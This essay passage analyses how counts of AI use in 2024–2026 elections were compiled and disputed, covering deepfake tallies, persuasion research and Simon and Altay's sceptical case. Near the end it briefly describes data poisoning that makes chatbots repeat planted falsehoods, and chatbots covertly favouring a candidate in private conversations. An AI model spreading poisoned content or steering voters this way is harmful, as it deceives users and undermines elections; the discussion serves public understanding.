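France provides a check on the Indian comparison because DGAP applied the same method there. DGAP's *France* lists 14 cases from 482 articles, covering both the European and the National Assembly elections, while the IPIE lists 10. The local searches found 40% more cases than the IPIE in France and 107% more in India. The French counts are so small that two or three cases either way would change the comparison considerably. If the IPIE left out the European campaign, the true French gap is even narrower.

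Language may explain part of the difference. French is one widely read language, while Indian campaigns run in dozens. DGAP warns that misinformation in regional languages is hard for fact-checkers and detection software to catch, so its own count of 62 cases may be too low. A tally that relies on English-language media, as the German Marshall Fund's did, would be more likely to include an incident reported in Delhi's English newspapers than one that spread in a village WhatsApp group in Telugu.

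But counts also differ widely for English-speaking countries. The German Marshall Fund had four British entries, while the Turing Institute found 16 British cases, even though it counted only those that had gone viral. Language cannot explain that difference. The institute was watching one campaign closely and counted any type of AI disinformation, while the German Marshall Fund was following dozens of elections under narrower rules.

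CIVICUS suggests that countries with few or no IPIE entries may have had less press coverage or fewer people online. Low internet use cannot be the reason in Belgium, Finland or Lithuania, where nearly everyone is online. A local search like the one in India could show whether the IPIE missed reports in those three countries.

If the IPIE had missed cases everywhere at the rate it did in France, the true world total would be about 300. At the rate for India, it would be about 440. Neither figure is a usable estimate, because DGAP chose prominent elections and counted more kinds of AI than the IPIE did.

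## How the count was used in the dispute, June 2025 to late 2026

Stuart Thompson and Steven Lee Myers, the New York Times reporters who called AI decisive in Romania, used the IPIE's figures in the same article to show how far AI had spread. The version in the Oman Observer says that AI "was used in more than 80%" of the 2024 elections, but the IPIE's figure was 80% of countries, or 40 of 50. International IDEA lists 74 national elections, so "more than 80%" would mean at least 60 elections with AI use. The IPIE's count establishes only that there were at least 40, or 54%. The real number may be higher, since some countries voted twice and others were not among the 50, but the count does not show that.

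The reporters also treated the quarter of incidents that came from candidates as the benign part of the count. "Not all uses were nefarious", they wrote, and gave translated speeches as an example. But according to CIVICUS, only 38% of the candidates' incidents were beneficial. The article therefore made AI use look more widespread than the IPIE had found, and made politicians' use of it look more benign.

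CIVICUS's own report, by Phumzile Van Damme, drew the opposite lesson from the same data. She wrote that the IPIE had found "just 215 instances" of deepfake electoral disinformation, far fewer than expected. She said of three researchers who had called the fears overblown in 2023, "They were right." The 215 included harmless uses, so the number of deceptive deepfakes must be smaller, which would have helped her argument. Her use of "just" is also a problem, because none of the prominent warnings had forecast a number of incidents to compare with 215.

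Thompson and Myers relied on the percentages, which sound large, while Van Damme relied on the total, which sounds small for a year when billions of people could vote. Their conclusions are closer than their choice of figures suggests. Van Damme also thinks that cheap fakes, AI-made media and platform algorithms are eroding trust in elections. She reports some of the more worrying findings, including that all the foreign incidents involved malign uses and that 79% of incidents with no known source involved suspected political manipulation.

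The claim that AI is wearing down democracy rests mostly on the reporters' other evidence. They report that a Russian operation used ChatGPT during Germany's 2025 election and built an X account with 27,000 followers. They also cite University of Notre Dame researchers who found that AI-generated accounts could easily evade detection on eight social media platforms. In The Irish Times' longer version, Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue says that propagandists once had to choose between quality from human troll farms and quantity from bots, and can now have both. All of this is evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce and post, but whether that matters depends on whether production was ever the main obstacle.

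### Simon and Altay's argument

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in July 2025, makes the most thorough case that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. It limits the argument to broadly democratic countries. Simon and Altay were two of the three researchers Van Damme had praised.

Like Kapoor and Narayanan before them, they first argue that AI does not give voters more time to look at things. Spending on the 2024 American elections exceeded $15 billion, so any new fake had to compete with a great deal of other material. Their most useful evidence on this point comes from India, where Garimella and Chauchard analysed 2 million WhatsApp messages. Fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral messages, about 1%, contained AI-generated content. Because the study started from messages that people had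 passed on, it is better evidence of exposure than press reports, however numerous.

Even a message that people see usually changes few minds. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no change in turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages written by GPT-4 persuaded readers, but that tailoring them to the individual made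 no statistically significant difference.

These are good tests of ordinary political persuasion but tell us less about the effect of lies over when or how to vote. The robocall in Biden's cloned voice was meant to keep Democrats at home, and could have succeeded without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. Even an average effect close to zero could matter in a very close race, and Aggarwal and colleagues found effects on turnout that were distinguishable from zero.

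Simon and Altay's next premise is that people who consume a lot of misinformation mostly go looking for it and can already find plenty online. They cite a 2024 review by Budak and colleagues, who found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out. They also cite a meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, who on average were good at recognising false news but too suspicious of true news. This last finding is less reassuring, because if people already doubt accurate reports too much, fakes could do harm by adding to that doubt even when nobody believes them.

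Lastly, Simon and Altay argue that people judge a video more by its source than by how good it looks. A shaky phone clip broadcast by the BBC will carry more weight than a polished one from a stranger. But AI can counterfeit the trusted source too, as in the fake France 24 report about a plot to kill Macron. They could answer that the fake reached people through Dmitry Medvedev, not France 24, so anyone who cared about the source had a reason to doubt it. That answer works for a link on social media, but much less well for a phone call in a familiar voice.

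In their review of 2024, Simon and Altay do not mention the IPIE's count, which had come out about two months earlier. They rely on the Alan Turing Institute's low counts, Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis and several figures from fact-checkers. Logically Facts, for example, found AI misinformation in 1.35% of its 1,695 fact-checks, or about 23. They also cite a South African study that found very little AI-made content, most of it crude and easy to recognise. Inga Trauthig, who led the IPIE's analysis, co-edited the series in which that study appeared, so she oversaw both a finding that the sceptics cite and the count that the New York Times used to show how widespread AI had become.

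Simon and Altay reason that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, it would have left traces, such as results far out of line with the polls, even in poor data. They accept that subtler influence could have gone undetected. Like Brennen and colleagues, they want researchers to have better access to platform data.

### Frequent use and small effects

AI can be common in campaigns and still have little effect on results, because the effect depends on how many people see the material and how many of them then vote differently. Suppose 100 fakes each reach 50,000 different voters in an electorate of 50 million, or 10% of voters in total. If one in a hundred of those people changes their vote, the fakes change 50,000 votes, or 0.1% of the electorate. A tally would include 100 incidents, more than three times as many as the IPIE recorded in any country. In a local race decided by 400 votes,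 one deceptive phone call that kept 500 of the loser's supporters at home would change the winner and add one incident to the tally.

Much of campaigns' use of AI is never counted as an incident. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democratic Party, which found that most American campaign teams limited AI to low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails and social media posts. Reporters have little reason to write about a campaign email that AI helped to draft. Campaigns therefore probably used AI far more than 215 times in 2024, but that is no reason to think it had a larger effect on the results.

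### Growing volume and other harms

The International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), which works with election authorities around the world, replied to the sceptics without naming any of them. IFES's *Brave New Ballot* gives two reasons for continued vigilance: AI-made content is likely to grow in volume, and its misuse can harm democracy in ways unrelated to who wins.

The prediction about volume is probably right, but it does not address the argument about attention. If people already see only a tiny part of what others post, doubling the supply may mostly add posts that nobody sees. To rebut that argument, IFES would need evidence that exposure is rising too, which a growing list of incidents does not provide.

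The two sides largely agree about harms other than a changed election result. Simon and Altay warn that a fixation on election results distracts from AI-made fake nudes, which people use to humiliate women and drive them out of public life. They also think concern about AI can draw attention away from older threats to elections, such as voter intimidation, purges of the electoral roll and attacks on the press. The remaining disagreement is about priorities, and an incident count can do little to resolve it because it gives a fake nude and a festival greeting the same weight.

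AI's effect on trust is harder to determine. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's capabilities and dangers, told the New York Times that AI was muddling public debate so badly that people were becoming disillusioned. A small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe gives this some support. People who had seen deepfakes rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them that the deepfakes were fake. Simon and Altay doubt that the effect extends to news outlets people already rely on.

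Warnings about AI can also damage trust. *Addressing the Risks of Generative AI for Democracy* (2025), a policy brief for the European University Institute, reports that people trust election outcomes less when electoral commissions acknowledge AI as a major threat. Simon and Altay had raised the same worry in July, citing an American survey in which four out of five people were at least somewhat concerned about AI's role in election misinformation. People who consumed more news about AI were more concerned, though this may be because worried people read more about AI. Simon and Altay expect any harm from alarmist talk to be small compared with the long decline of trust in institutions.

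Electoral commissions can still warn voters about specific fakes. A warning that a fake call is giving out the wrong polling date may reduce trust somewhat, but voters also learn what to ignore. Announcing that AI played a harmful role in 69% of incidents worldwide has a similar effect on trust and gives voters nothing they can use.

### Later counts

The IPIE does not appear to have repeated its count for 2025 or 2026. Van Damme found no comprehensive data on election deepfakes in 2025 and noted that news coverage had declined, so the same search might have found fewer incidents even if AI use had not fallen.

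In July 2026, Gulbrandsen and colleagues published an article in New Media & Society that returned to the 2024 elections. Its categories separate whether the communicator is authentic from whether the content is correct. This distinction helps with cases that "harmful" and "beneficial" describe poorly. Modi's translated speeches come from the real politician and can be accurate. A message in a dead leader's cloned voice has a false speaker even if everything in it is true, while a party can publish an AI-made lie under its own name. Like the IPIE, though, Gulbrandsen and colleagues could classify only what had come to public attention.

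The most widely usable figures over time come from Surfshark, a vendor with a commercial interest in people worrying about online threats. Surfshark headlined its *Global map* (2025) with the claim that election deepfakes had "reached 3.8B people". That was the combined population of the 38 countries with at least one incident, including children and everyone else who never saw a deepfake. Gibson reported an equivalent figure of 4.2 billion for the company's October 2026 tally of 235 incidents.

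In its 2025 edition, Surfshark found deepfake incidents in 33 of the 87 countries that had held elections since 2023, or 38%. That is less than half the IPIE's 80%, although Surfshark covered a longer period. Part of the gap may come from a less thorough search, but much of it probably arises because Surfshark counted only deepfakes instead of every use of generative AI.

Surfshark found nine incidents in 2021 and 2022 combined, then a sharp rise in 2023, and between 52 and 74 a year from 2024 onwards. It recorded 28 in the United States in all of 2024 and 34 in the first nine months of 2026, an increase of 21%. The full-year increase is probably larger, because October is usually the busiest month of an American campaign. But with numbers this small, a few extra stories could account for much of the difference. Surfshark listed only one incident for Romania, where the New York Times had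 called AI decisive.

Among the incidents with a known channel, 84% spread through social media and 11% through news and broadcast media, leaving about 5% for messaging apps, phone calls and websites together. But the German Marshall Fund had found that many deepfakes started in WhatsApp groups. Both findings may be right, since a fake that starts in a private group often enters the news only after somebody posts it publicly.

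The Observatory of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence of Catalonia, at the University of Girona, made a much larger claim after studying incidents from 2023 to 2026. Diari Catalunya reported the finding in its headline, *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*. The observatory's list of tools with a high potential for manipulation includes automated amplification bots and psychological targeting, neither of which requires generative AI. Its director said that the study was not about whether these uses had changed election results, "but they did alter it in some way," which a count of malicious uses cannot show.

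Local researchers were again finding more material than global lists would probably capture. In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, before the official campaign began. Detection tools often failed to identify them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). This is a problem for any count that depends on someone recognising AI content.

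The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the national party committee that works to elect Republican senators, openly used deepfake videos of candidates in its advertisements for the 2026 US midterms. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) states that such advertisements were eroding voter trust. The entry is an AI-written summary and gives no measurement of trust before or after the advertisements ran. Anyone who later counts it as a documented harm will be relying on a description, as with the IPIE's 69%.

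By November 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, whose earlier low counts the sceptics had used, was also describing new problems: financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. It warned of data poisoning, in which someone plants false material where a chatbot will pick it up and repeat it to users.

### Chatbots that persuade

Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, noted that millions of people were using chatbots both to find and to create information about elections. His guest was Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, who had just co-written a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. A chatbot can do either, and it can also try to persuade a voter in conversation, which is close to what Hawley had asked Altman about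 in 2023.

Experiments published in Science and Nature tested that possibility. According to Digital Watch's *Campaigning in the age of generative AI*, chatbots moved a "non-trivial share" of undecided voters towards a chosen candidate simply by presenting persuasive content. These experiments challenge the sceptics more seriously than another list of deepfakes would, because an experiment can show that the chatbot caused the change. A chatbot can also respond to a voter's objections, which the messages tested in most of the advertising studies could not do.

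Simon and Altay had accepted from earlier experiments of this kind that chatbots can change minds, for instance by reducing belief in conspiracy theories. Their main reservation was that researchers had paid the participants to talk to the chatbot. Outside a study, a campaign must first get voters to start the conversation, and Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that traditional campaigning was still much easier to scale. Simon and Altay also cited a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news.

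That reservation matters less as more people ask chatbots about politics of their own accord, because nobody then has to pay to reach them. A campaign would still need some way to influence the answers. Simon and Altay noted that no AI company had offered to sell political parties such influence, but they could not rule out that a company might bias the answers for its own political reasons. Outsiders could influence the answers through the data poisoning that the Alan Turing Institute describes.

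An incident count would capture little of this kind of influence. Journalists can question a chatbot and report false answers, and the Catalan observatory's examples include Grok, the chatbot on X, spreading false information about the Democratic candidate in 2024. That might count as one incident, however many people received the answers. A chatbot that used only true statements to favour one candidate would probably not be counted, because each user sees only their own conversation and may find nothing in it to report. To detect such favouritism, researchers would need to question chatbots systematically, study records of real conversations, or compare voters who had used a chatbot with similar voters who had not.
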